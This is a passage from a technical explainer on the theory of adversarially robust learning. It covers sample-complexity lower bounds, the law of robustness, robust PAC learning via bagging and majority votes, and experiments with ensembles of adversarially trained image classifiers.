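| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 20,345 | 0.004% | 99.998% |
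| 4 | 10,000 | 1,346 | 10,760 | almost 0 | 71% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 935 | 7,530 | almost 0 | 0.4% |

With one example, each weight is the true value of 1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. This noise mostly cancels on ordinary inputs, but not under attack. The weights have an average size of about 4.07, so the attacker can remove 0.5 × 4.07, or about 2.03, from the score per input value, while the signal contributes only 1. Averaging ten examples reduces the average size to 1.51 and the amount the attacker can remove to 0.75, less than the signal contributes.

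The classifier withstands the same attack on its own training examples in all three cases, because w contains each example's noise as well as its signal. With one training example, its score is about 260,000, far more than the attacker can remove. The robust generalization gap is therefore nearly 100 points with one example, about 71 points with four and 0.4 points with ten. The standard generalization gap is close to zero in all three cases.

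These figures describe only the averaging classifier. The lower bound for all algorithms is practically zero at these values, so it doesn't rule out a method that needs fewer examples. The 71 percent typically varies by about 6 points in either direction, depending on which four examples are drawn.

### From Gaussian clouds to images

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to see whether real images behave similarly. The networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same standard accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, where standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

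The theorem doesn't show how many images a network needs. Real classes may have much less noise relative to their signal than the theorem assumes. The lower bound also averages over all values of θ, so an algorithm might work well for the one that describes real images even if it works badly for most others. Convolutional networks already have some suitable knowledge built in, because they apply the same local filters across an image. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more such knowledge could reduce the amount of data needed.

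### The Bernoulli model

The extra data requirement also depends on the distribution, as a second model from the same paper shows. Its inputs and the vector θ contain only the values 1 and −1. The i-th input value equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. If τ is at least a certain constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a standard error of at most 1 percent.

Linear classifiers face the same difficulty as before. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each value matches its class 60 percent of the time. A linear classifier built from one example gives new examples of class +1 an average score of 400, with a standard deviation of about 100. Its error rate without an attack is about 0.003 percent. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 lowers the score by 1,000, so the classifier gets nearly every input wrong.

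For budgets of order τ, linear classifiers need on the order of √d examples, up to logarithms. The 2018 lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues explain this with coin flips. A robust linear classifier must get the sign of nearly every θᵢ right, and telling a coin with bias τ from a fair one takes on the order of 1/τ² flips, which is on the order of √d when τ is proportional to d^(−1/4). More data doesn't help against larger budgets. Even a linear classifier that uses the true θ has an average score of only 2,000 in the example above, so a budget above 0.2 is enough to make it misclassify most inputs.

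A simple nonlinear step removes the problem. The classifier first replaces every nonnegative value with 1 and every negative value with −1. An attack with a budget below 1 cannot change the sign of a value that started at 1 or −1, so this step recovers the original input exactly. The robust error of the classifier built from one example then equals its standard error.

The two models need similar amounts of data for standard learning but very different amounts for robust learning, so a task that is easy to learn in the standard sense may still be hard to learn robustly. No nonlinear step could help in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound covers every classifier. The Bernoulli model resembles MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to their MNIST networks, the networks needed much less data to reach the same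 robust accuracy. Even with ordinary training, networks with this layer nearly matched the best robustness then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate colour values matter.

### When more data widens the difference from ordinary training

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can increase the difference in standard performance between a robust model and an ordinary one. They measure this difference as the robust model's standard test loss minus the ordinary model's. It is a version of the accuracy cost, calculated with loss instead of accuracy, and not the robust generalization gap.

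Their main result assumes Gaussian classes, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, a linear classifier with weights of limited size, and the loss −y(w·x). Ordinary training then gives each feature the largest permitted weight, with the same sign as the feature's average in the training data (after multiplying each example by its label). Robust training does the same if the average's absolute value is larger than ε. If it is smaller, an attack could cancel the feature, so the best weight is zero.

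Suppose every feature's true average is μ and its noise is σ. If ε is smaller than μ, the difference between the two models first grows with more data and later shrinks towards zero. For μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.5, it is about 11 times as large at 14 examples as at one, and by 100 examples it has fallen to about 5 percent of its peak. With little data, the ordinary model often gets a feature's sign wrong, so dropping the feature does little harm. With more data, the ordinary model gets the sign right more often, but the robust model still drops useful features whose measured average falls below ε. Eventually the measured average is almost always above ε, and the two models agree.

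If ε is larger than μ, the difference grows with every additional example. With enough data, the robust model learns that the attacker can cancel each feature, so it ignores features that remain useful on clean inputs.

The result doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because more data can lower robust error while the difference in standard loss grows. A large difference in loss also need not mean a difference in accuracy, because the loss −y(w·x) keeps falling as the score of a correctly classified example rises. Chen and colleagues report similar trends for a Bernoulli model and, in experiments, for a simple linear regression.

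### When adversarial training raises robust error

With very few examples, adversarial training can do worse than ordinary training against the attack it is meant to defend against. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) proved this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* for what they call directed attacks, which concentrate on the information that determines the class. For example, darkening the bird in a photograph hides the bird without changing what it is.

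In their linear model, the first input value is exactly +a or −a, depending on the class, and the other values are pure noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can change only the first value, by less than a, so the true class never changes. The theorem also requires that the number of examples be less than d − 1. The noise alone is then enough to separate the training examples perfectly. Let γ be the largest margin that the noise values alone allow. Gradient descent converges to the classifier with the largest overall margin, and its robust error is

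$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(a-\epsilon_{\text{train}})(a-\epsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right)$$

when the training budget is below a. Increasing the training budget always raises this error.

With 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, a = 6, σ = 1 and a test budget of 4.5, the margin γ is about 4.4. Ordinary training gives a robust error of about 2 percent, while adversarial training with the same budget gives about 30 percent. Adversarial training moves the first value of every training example from ±6 to ±1.5, so that value becomes a weaker clue than the accidental patterns in the noise. The classifier therefore relies more on the noise, which is useless for new examples. It also becomes less sensitive to changes in the first value, but its extra mistakes outweigh this benefit. With more examples, γ shrinks because a pattern in the noise has to fit all of them.

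Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal in networks trained on photographs of water birds and land birds. Under an attack that changes the lighting on the bird, adversarial training raised robust error when the training set was small and lowered it when the set was large. An ordinary network had less than 10 percent standard error even when trained on the smallest set. The effect also occurred on CIFAR-10 with an attack that covers a 2 × 2 square of the image. The theorem extends to small ℓ1 changes, which can concentrate on one input value, but not to the usual ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training has repeatedly lowered robust error against ℓ∞ attacks, which may change the image mostly in directions that have little to do with the true class.

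### The law of robustness

A network also needs enough parameters to represent a robust classifier. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) studied this requirement in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measuring a function's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant. If this constant is small, a small attack cannot change the output much.

The law concerns n training examples with d input values each and a function f from a class with p parameters. Let s² be the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the average squared error of f on the training data is below s² by some amount m, then with high probability

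$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{m}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where ≳ leaves out constants and logarithms. Even the true average label for each input has a squared error of about s², so a function with a lower error has fitted some of the noise. Doing this with about n parameters forces the Lipschitz constant up to the order of √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Keeping it constant takes on the order of nd parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

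Besides label noise, the theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the function changes at a limited rate as they change. It also assumes that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, which means that the output of any smooth function is close to its average for nearly all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

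Suppose the labels are random choices of 1 and −1, and f has Lipschitz constant L. Isoperimetry implies that f is nearly constant on most inputs, so it cannot output both 1 and −1 often, and the rarer value has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If both labels are common, the chance that f fits all n examples is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a class of N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times larger. A class with p parameters behaves roughly like one with log N = p, up to logarithmic factors, so a fit is very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

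A simple construction shows that about nd parameters are also enough. The function stores every training example and places a smooth bump of height yᵢ around each xᵢ, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. On a high-dimensional sphere, however, new inputs are almost always too far from the training examples to fall on any bump, so the function outputs zero for them. The law gives a necessary condition for smooth fitting, but even a smooth fit does not guarantee low robust test error.

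Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with real networks, though they acknowledge that the comparison is speculative. If MNIST effectively has between 15 and 150 dimensions, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 percent at 3 million. The law overestimates the model size at which accuracy jumped, but it comes much closer than the rule that a model needs about as many parameters as examples. Similar reasoning for ImageNet gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The comparison relies on guesses for both the effective dimension and the noise level, and it applies an ℓ2 result to ℓ∞ attacks.

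The law does not apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that this is consistent with the success of early stopping against robust overfitting. Training a large network and then transferring its behaviour to a small one does not avoid the requirement unless the large network is exponentially large.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of nd parameters depends on isoperimetry, an assumption that Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) removed in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. For arbitrary distributions on a bounded region, their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order n^(1/d), regardless of the number of parameters. For CIFAR-10's n and d, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is almost uninformative for such images.

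*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) considers an intermediate case in which a smooth function may stray from its average somewhat more often than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds if p, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. A model with nd parameters far exceeds that limit when d is large, so only a weaker bound applies. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the weaker bound requires only about n√d parameters for a smooth fit, or roughly 3 million for CIFAR-10. Peter also constructs distributions for which this bound on smoothness has the correct order of magnitude when the model is extremely large.

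Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, in which only the last layer is trained. These models were not robust at any size, while another type of model reached the law's limit at about nd parameters.

The original law applies to functions with numerical outputs, but a classifier outputs labels. For classifiers, *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It doesn't use the Lipschitz constant of the underlying scores, because halving all the scores halves that constant without changing any prediction. The paper proves that the average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when d is large, p is at least n, and the training error is below the lowest achievable test error by a fixed amount. A classifier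 that fits its data this closely with only about n parameters must therefore have a boundary very near most inputs. Keeping the average distance constant as d grows takes about nd parameters, as in the original law.

This version assumes isoperimetry and a finite class of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. It also requires every classifier to make some errors on new data. A large average distance does not imply low robust error, because many inputs can still be vulnerable. Von Berg and colleagues also found that the average distance increased with network width on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

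### Robust fitting and robust prediction

A network can need far more parameters to be robust on new inputs than on its training inputs. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves this for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The paper assumes that inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for attack budgets below ε. If the budget is below ε/2, about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for zero robust error on n training examples of dimension d. For some distributions, robustness on new inputs requires a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even though a linear classifier has zero standard error on the same distributions.

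The construction places inputs on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates and gives every grid point an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below it for the other, so a linear classifier can separate the classes using this coordinate alone. But the attacker can set it to 1/2 for every input. A robust network must then determine each label from the grid position, which requires storing the labels of all the grid points.

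If ε = 0.05, the grid can have ten positions in each direction. In 61 dimensions it has 10⁶⁰ points, and a model provably needs at least on the order of 10¹⁰ parameters to get its robust test error below a certain constant. The proof uses the VC dimension, so it applies to any type of model whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with its number of parameters. It assumes only that the distribution does not give too little probability to any part of the grid, and it holds for arbitrarily small attack budgets.

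The easy clue may also explain why ordinary training does not find robust features. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that if perturbed data are harder to fit than clean data, a network that minimizes ordinary training error will fit simple features first and miss the complex robust ones.

Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than poor algorithms, causes the low robust test accuracy seen in practice. Their theorem supports this only for worst-case labels, while the labels of real photographs follow patterns that a network can exploit. They also prove that if the data lie on a suitably regular k-dimensional surface inside the larger d-dimensional space, the required network size is roughly exponential in k instead of d. Some data on such surfaces still need a number of parameters exponential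 in k. Estimates cited by Bubeck and Sellke put k slightly above 10 for MNIST and at about 40 for ImageNet, which is far smaller than d in both cases.

### The law and the robust generalization gap

Bubeck and Sellke left open how training error and smoothness relate to robust error on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026) take up this question in *Does Order Matter*. They use squared loss and define the robust generalization gap as a difference in loss. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L, its ordinary training loss is R, and the attacker can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ρ. The attack can change the output by at most Lρ, so the robust training loss is at most (√R + Lρ)². The robust test loss cannot be below the noise level s², and therefore

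$$\text{robust generalization gap}\;\ge\; s^2-\big(\sqrt R+L\rho\big)^2$$

If the noise level is 0.25, the training loss is 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. A smooth function that fits the noise must therefore have a robust generalization gap.

The inequality doesn't explain why the robust gap exceeds the standard one in practice, because the same calculation guarantees a larger gap without an attack (0.21) than with one (0.16). A less smooth function with L = 3 has no guaranteed robust gap, because its robust training loss may be as high as 0.25. The lack of a guaranteed gap doesn't make it a better model, since its robust test loss is still at least 0.25.

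More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on L from the gap. For the full class of functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is of order n^(1/d), the same as without isoperimetry, so adding an attack does not change the order. When they consider only functions with a small average squared robust loss, the bound also depends on ρ. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, and More and colleagues note that including it would take a further assumption such as isoperimetry. It therefore remains open whether having too few parameters causes the robust generalization gap in the way that it limits smooth fitting under the law.

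## How many examples robust learning needs when nothing is assumed about the data

The lower bound for the Gaussian model applies to a single family of distributions. Nobody knows the distribution of real photographs, so learning theorists also look for guarantees that hold for every distribution. In exchange, they compare the learner only with classifiers in a fixed class H, such as all networks of one design.

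A learner robustly learns H if, for any positive α and δ, some number of training examples is enough to ensure that

$$\Pr\Big[\text{robust error}(f)\;\le\;\min_{h\in H}\text{robust error}(h)+\alpha\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

for every distribution. Here f is the learner's output, and the probability is over the random draw of the training examples. If the best member of H has 10 percent robust error, α is 1 percent and δ is 5 percent, the learner must reach 11 percent on at least 95 of every 100 training sets. Theorists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In the realizable setting, some member of H has no robust error at all. The agnostic setting drops that assumption.

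### VC dimension

The number of examples depends on how rich H is, and the usual measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that members of H can label in every possible way. (In the Gaussian model, d stood for the number of input values.)

Threshold classifiers on a line answer 1 to the right of some threshold and 0 to the left. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line, with either label on either side, have a VC dimension of 3. They can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but Gourdeau explains that any four points have some labelling they can't produce. If the points are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by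 the other three, no line separates it from them.

A class with finite VC dimension can fit only a small fraction of the possible labellings of a large set of points. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label q points in at most (eq/d)^d ways when q is at least d. Lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, so they can label 100 points in fewer than 750,000 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible ways.

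Ordinary learning needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/α examples in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/α² in the agnostic one. Empirical risk minimization, which chooses the member of H with the fewest training mistakes, comes close to these rates.

### Robust empirical risk minimization

The obvious counterpart for robust learning is to choose the member of H with the lowest robust error on the training set:

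$$\hat h\in\arg\min_{h\in H}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{z\in U(x_i)}\mathbf 1\{h(z)\ne y_i\}$$

Adversarial training approximates this robust minimizer by replacing the count of mistakes with a smooth loss and using an attack to estimate the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations.

The minimizer is a proper learner, meaning its output always belongs to H. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of several members of H. Improper learners have little advantage in ordinary learning, but Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that some classes can be robustly learned only by improper learners.

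### A class that defeats every proper learner

Their counterexample is a class of classifiers with a VC dimension of only 1. It uses 3,000 inputs, all labeled +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier outputs +1 everywhere except at 1,000 isolated points, its flaws. For each choice of 1,000 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier with a single flaw in each chosen input's perturbation set. The flaws never fall on the inputs themselves, and no two classifiers share a flaw.

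The VC dimension is at most 1 because no two points can receive all four possible labellings. If one of the points is not a flaw of any classifier, every classifier labels it +1. If both are flaws of the same classifier, every other classifier labels both +1, so no classifier labels exactly one of them −1. If they are flaws of different classifiers, no classifier labels both −1.

Now suppose the data come from 2,000 of the 3,000 inputs, each equally likely, and the learner isn't told which 2,000. One classifier in the class has no robust error, because all its flaws lie near the 1,000 inputs that never occur. After 1,000 training examples, at least 2,000 inputs are still unseen, and at least half of these occur in the data. A proper learner must choose a classifier with 1,000 flaws. It does best to choose one whose flaws all lie near unseen inputs, but on average at least 500 of them still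 affect inputs that occur. Its expected robust error is therefore at least 500/2,000, or 25 percent, even though its robust training error is zero and every classifier in the class has zero standard error.

More data would solve this particular problem, so Montasser and colleagues combine such classes, one for each sample size, into a single infinite class, arranged so that its VC dimension is still 1. For any proper learner and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which the learner has more than 12.5 percent robust error with probability at least 1/7, even though a member of the class has zero robust error on that distribution.

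The argument for ordinary learning fails for robust learning because it relies on training error being close to true error for all members of H at once. For robust error, whether this holds depends on how many examples the members of H can get robustly right or wrong in every combination. That number can be arbitrarily large even when the VC dimension of H is 1.

An improper learner can solve the example by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers from the first class. At most one of them is wrong at any given point, so the majority vote is +1 everywhere, which is correct.

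The infinite class requires infinite perturbation sets, which digital images don't have. If each input has at most k permitted versions, a single robust minimizer succeeds with on the order of d·log(k)/α examples, up to further logarithmic factors, according to a result by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour that Montasser cites. This bound is still large in practice. Under the 8/255 budget, k can be 17³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image, and its natural logarithm is about 8,700.

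### The first improper learner

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation set. In the realizable setting, the learner works as follows.

1. Compute the robust minimizer for every subset of the training data of a certain size, proportional to d.
2. Collect all permitted versions of the training inputs, and group together the versions that no minimizer from step 1 treats differently. This leaves a finite number of groups.
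3. Choose minimizers one after another, each time giving more weight to the groups that earlier choices got wrong. (This is boosting, a standard way to combine weak classifiers.) Eventually at least 5/9 of the chosen minimizers are right on every group, so their majority vote has no robust training error.
4. Thin out the vote to a number of minimizers of order d*, the dual VC dimension.

The dual VC dimension is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H for which every combination of outputs occurs at some input.

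The guarantee comes from the small number of examples that determine the final vote. If k of the n training examples determine a classifier, and it has no robust error on any of the n, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true robust error is at most

$$\frac{k\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}$$

A classifier with a high robust error is unlikely to get all of the other n − k examples right by luck, and there are at most n^k ways to choose the k examples. With k = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 1 percent, the bound on the robust error is about 9 percent.

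In this construction k is of order d·d*, and d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 10, d* can reach 2,047, so the bound on the number of examples can be about two thousand times the bound for ordinary learning. The learner is also impractically slow, because it computes on the order of n^d minimizers, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 examples and d = 10. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence on d was necessary.

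### Voting over resampled data

Seven years later, in August 2026, Montasser proved that the answer is no and that a much simpler method, bagging, is enough. Bagging is a technique from the 1990s that trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the data and combines the results by vote. For each resample, the learner picks a random t between n/4 and n − 1 and draws t examples, with replacement, from the first t in the training set. It then computes a robust minimizer for each resample and outputs their majority vote. In the realizable setting, its robust error is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

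The proof depends on the order of two operations. Let f_S be the minimizer trained on a random sample S. An attacker who sees one minimizer can look for its personal flaws, and the resulting robust error may never shrink:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_S\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf 1\{f_S(z)\ne y\}\Big]\quad\text{can stay above a constant}$$

An attacker against the vote must instead find one altered input that fools many minimizers at once. Montasser shows that this gets harder with more data:

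$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)}\Pr_S\big[f_S(z)\ne y\big]\Big]\quad\text{shrinks towards zero}$$

In the counterexample, every classifier has 1,000 flaws but any given point is a flaw of at most one classifier.

The number of votes needed is of order d* + log(1/δ), because a vote among that many random minimizers closely matches the full vote on every input at once. For linear classifiers d* equals d, and for networks with simple threshold units it is polynomial in d. The worst classes still need exponentially many votes.

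Montasser also proved that this cannot be avoided in general. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner that computes fewer than d* minimizers can have robust error above 20 percent with probability at least 1/3. The theorem covers learners that access the class only through the minimizers they compute. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three minimizers achieves the optimal rate.

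The case d = 1, where d* is 3, shows the obstacle. Suppose the learner has obtained classifiers f₁ and f₂ but not f₃.

| Input | True label | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| v | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Each of f₁ and f₂ gives u and v the same label, so no combination of their answers can separate the two inputs. A majority vote that includes f₃ labels both correctly. In the full construction, many randomly rearranged copies of such inputs prevent the learner from recognizing u and v by other means, and the class is so large that the learner is unlikely to obtain the one classifier without robust error.

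### The optimal rates

In the agnostic setting, Montasser's bound contains extra logarithms. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, removed them with an independently developed method. If R* is the lowest robust error in H, their learner's robust error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

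for some constant C that depends on neither the class, the distribution nor the perturbation set. When R* is zero, only the last term remains, which gives the realizable rate. Otherwise the square root dominates for large n. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and R* = 10 percent, it is about 0.3 percentage points if we ignore C and the term for δ.

These rates are the best possible up to constants. An attacker who can't change anything, with U(x) = {x}, is one of the cases the theorem covers, and ordinary learning already needs this many examples. In the worst case over distributions, robust learning therefore takes no more data than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. (Both 2026 papers disclose that AI models, including versions of ChatGPT, helped to develop the proofs.)

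The table compares the three results, leaving out constants and the dependence on δ.

| Result | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic | Minimizers computed, realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues | d·d*/α, times logarithms | d·d*/α², times logarithms | n^d |
| Montasser | d/α | d/α², times logarithms | d* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | d/α | d/α² | 2^n per vote, or d* + log n with random subsets |

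Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and computes a robust minimizer on the examples kept. The exact version takes a vote of the minimizers from all 2^n subsets of the n training examples. This is the version to analyse because a vote over a modest number of random subsets approximates it.

### The counting proof

The proof for the realizable setting starts with any n examples on which some member of H has no robust error. For each example i, we leave it out, let the subsets of the other n − 1 examples vote, and check whether the attacker can make this vote mislabel example i. Let q be the number of examples on which the attacker succeeds. We claim that q is at most 60d, however large n is.

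1. For each of these q hard examples, fix one altered input z_i that the vote gets wrong.
2. Half of all 2^n subsets omit example i, and these are exactly the subsets that voted. At least half of their minimizers mislabel z_i, since the vote did. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce a minimizer that is wrong at z_i.
3. Averaged over all subsets, a minimizer is therefore wrong at no fewer than q/4 of the fixed inputs. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of the subsets produce minimizers that are wrong at q/5 or more of them.
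4. By Sauer's lemma, the members of H can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on the q fixed inputs (if q is below d, the claim is already true). Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^n / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
5. A minimizer never makes a robust error on an example it was trained on. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit all the examples on which the pattern has an error. There are at least q/5 of them, which leaves at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets.

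The last two steps can both hold only if

$$2^{q/5}\;\le\;16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}$$

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows polynomially. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. The same calculation shows that q must be less than 60d for every larger d.

The argument does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets, because it uses only one altered input per hard example. Robust training matters in Step 5, because if the minimizers were right only on the unmodified training inputs, keeping example i would not prevent an error at z_i.

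A new example is statistically no different from a left-out one, so the expected robust error of a vote based on n − 1 examples is at most 60d/n. For d = 10 and n = 60,000, that is 1 percent. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, the learner repeats the procedure on initial segments of different lengths from the training set and takes a majority vote over the results. This vote can fail on an example only if at least half of the segment votes fail on it, so its robust error is at most twice their average.

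In the agnostic setting, minimizers can misclassify even their training examples, and a simple majority vote is too crude. The learner instead computes the share of minimizers that output 1, averages this share over initial segments, and uses held-out examples to choose a threshold above which it outputs 1.

### Why the Gaussian model is not a counterexample

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. The 2026 theorems appear to contradict this because the two results compare different things. The table uses the example of linear classifiers on inputs with 10,000 values, which have a VC dimension of about 10,000. It gives the rough number of examples needed for a fixed accuracy, ignoring constants and logarithms.

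| Distribution | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | 1 | 100 |
| Hardest distribution for each task | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Schmidt and colleagues compare the entries in the upper row, and Hanneke and Shaeiri compare those in the lower row. Ordinary learning needs unusually few examples in the Gaussian model because thousands of weak signals add up. Robust learning in that model needs many more, about the square root of the number of input values, but still far fewer than the distribution-free bound, which is linear in that number.

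The Gaussian classes overlap, so no linear classifier is perfect and the agnostic bound applies. But with the values used earlier (σ = 5 and ε = 0.5), a classifier built from the true class centres has practically no robust error, so R* is very small and the agnostic bound is almost the same as the realizable one.

The upper row may be more relevant to an engineer with one particular dataset, because robustness can multiply the number of examples needed on that dataset even though the worst case over all datasets is unchanged. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) cites work by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn showing that the gap is at most linear in the dimension.

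### What the guarantees depend on

All these theorems use the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the prediction with the original label. Gourdeau proved that, under the error-region definition, no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the attacker can change only one bit, because the data may not determine the true labels of the altered inputs.

The learner must also know the perturbation set, because the minimizer searches it during training, and the guarantee doesn't extend to attacks outside that set. The minimizer must be exact too. A classifier that makes no errors under PGD on its training images may still have errors that PGD missed, and step 5 of the counting proof then fails.

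Exact minimization can be computationally infeasible even when data are plentiful. In a task designed by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn, the first bit of each input reveals the label, so ordinary learning is trivial. An attacker who sets that bit to 0 forces the classifier to rely on the remaining bits. For one class these are truly random, and for the other they come from a cryptographic generator whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. A fast robust classifier exists, since it can have the key built in, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast algorithm can learn it from examples. This classifier tolerates only a few changed bits. Degwekar and colleagues constructed tasks that are hard to learn in the same way, but where the robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits.

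They also proved a converse, that any task that is hard in their sense would provide the basis for a working encryption scheme. They would be surprised if classifying ordinary photographs provided one, and they suggest that a fast algorithm for natural tasks may exist but remain undiscovered. But their definition of hardness is strict. It requires one efficient attack that defeats every classifier a fast algorithm could learn, so image classification could fail to meet the definition and still be difficult.

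The guarantees are also vacuous for networks of realistic size. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound 60d/n is below 100 percent only if the VC dimension d is below about 830. A network's VC dimension is typically at least on the order of its number of weights, which runs into the millions. VC dimension can also greatly overstate how many examples robust learning needs. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme case of a class containing every possible classifier and an attacker who can turn any input into any other. The VC dimension is infinite, but only the two constant classifiers are worth considering, and one example is enough to choose between them in the realizable setting. Researchers still do not fully understand how many examples a given class needs against a given perturbation set.

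The theorems also give no guarantee for a single adversarially trained network, whose robust test accuracy can be far below its training accuracy. The 2019 counterexample shows that such a gap can persist for some classes, but Montasser and colleagues left open whether any realistic class of neural networks behaves this way. One network is enough if the class has a finite projection number k, meaning that for any collection of its members, the class contains one that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner then succeeds with about k·log(k) times as many examples as the vote. The class with isolated flaws lacks this property, because a vote of many members is nearly unanimous everywhere but every member has flaws.

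### Votes among real networks

Experiments with voting networks predate the 2026 theorems. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) combined bagging with adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It reported that bagging alone gave higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training of a single network, which is hard to believe today. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues describe the 2017 paper's attacks as weak.

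Devvrit and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with a different form of adversarial training, using the usual budget of 8/255. The best single network had 54.9 percent robust accuracy, and a majority vote of the three had 57.3 percent. Choosing the best three of seven networks raised the vote's robust accuracy to 59.8 percent. A vote has no gradient for an attacker to follow, so the team developed new attacks, including one that always targets the weakest network that is still correct. A better attack might lower these figures.

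Robust accuracy depends heavily on how the networks are combined. When the team added up the scores of the first three networks instead of counting votes, robust accuracy was only 51.9 percent, lower than that of the best member. On images made to attack the summed scores, two of the networks were still right about two thirds of the time, but the third was often wrong with enough confidence to outweigh them. *Learning from Peers* (2025) also averages outputs, but it trains the networks together on attacks against the whole group, so they lack the independence that bagging relies on.

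The networks in the 2020 experiments differed in their training method or random starting point, whereas the theorems require training with the same method on different subsets of the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether binomial bagging of adversarially trained networks would narrow the robust generalization gap or reduce robust overfitting. Bagging 100 networks, each trained on half of the images, would take about 50 times as much computation as training one network on all of them. Each network would probably be less robust because it was trained on fewer images.

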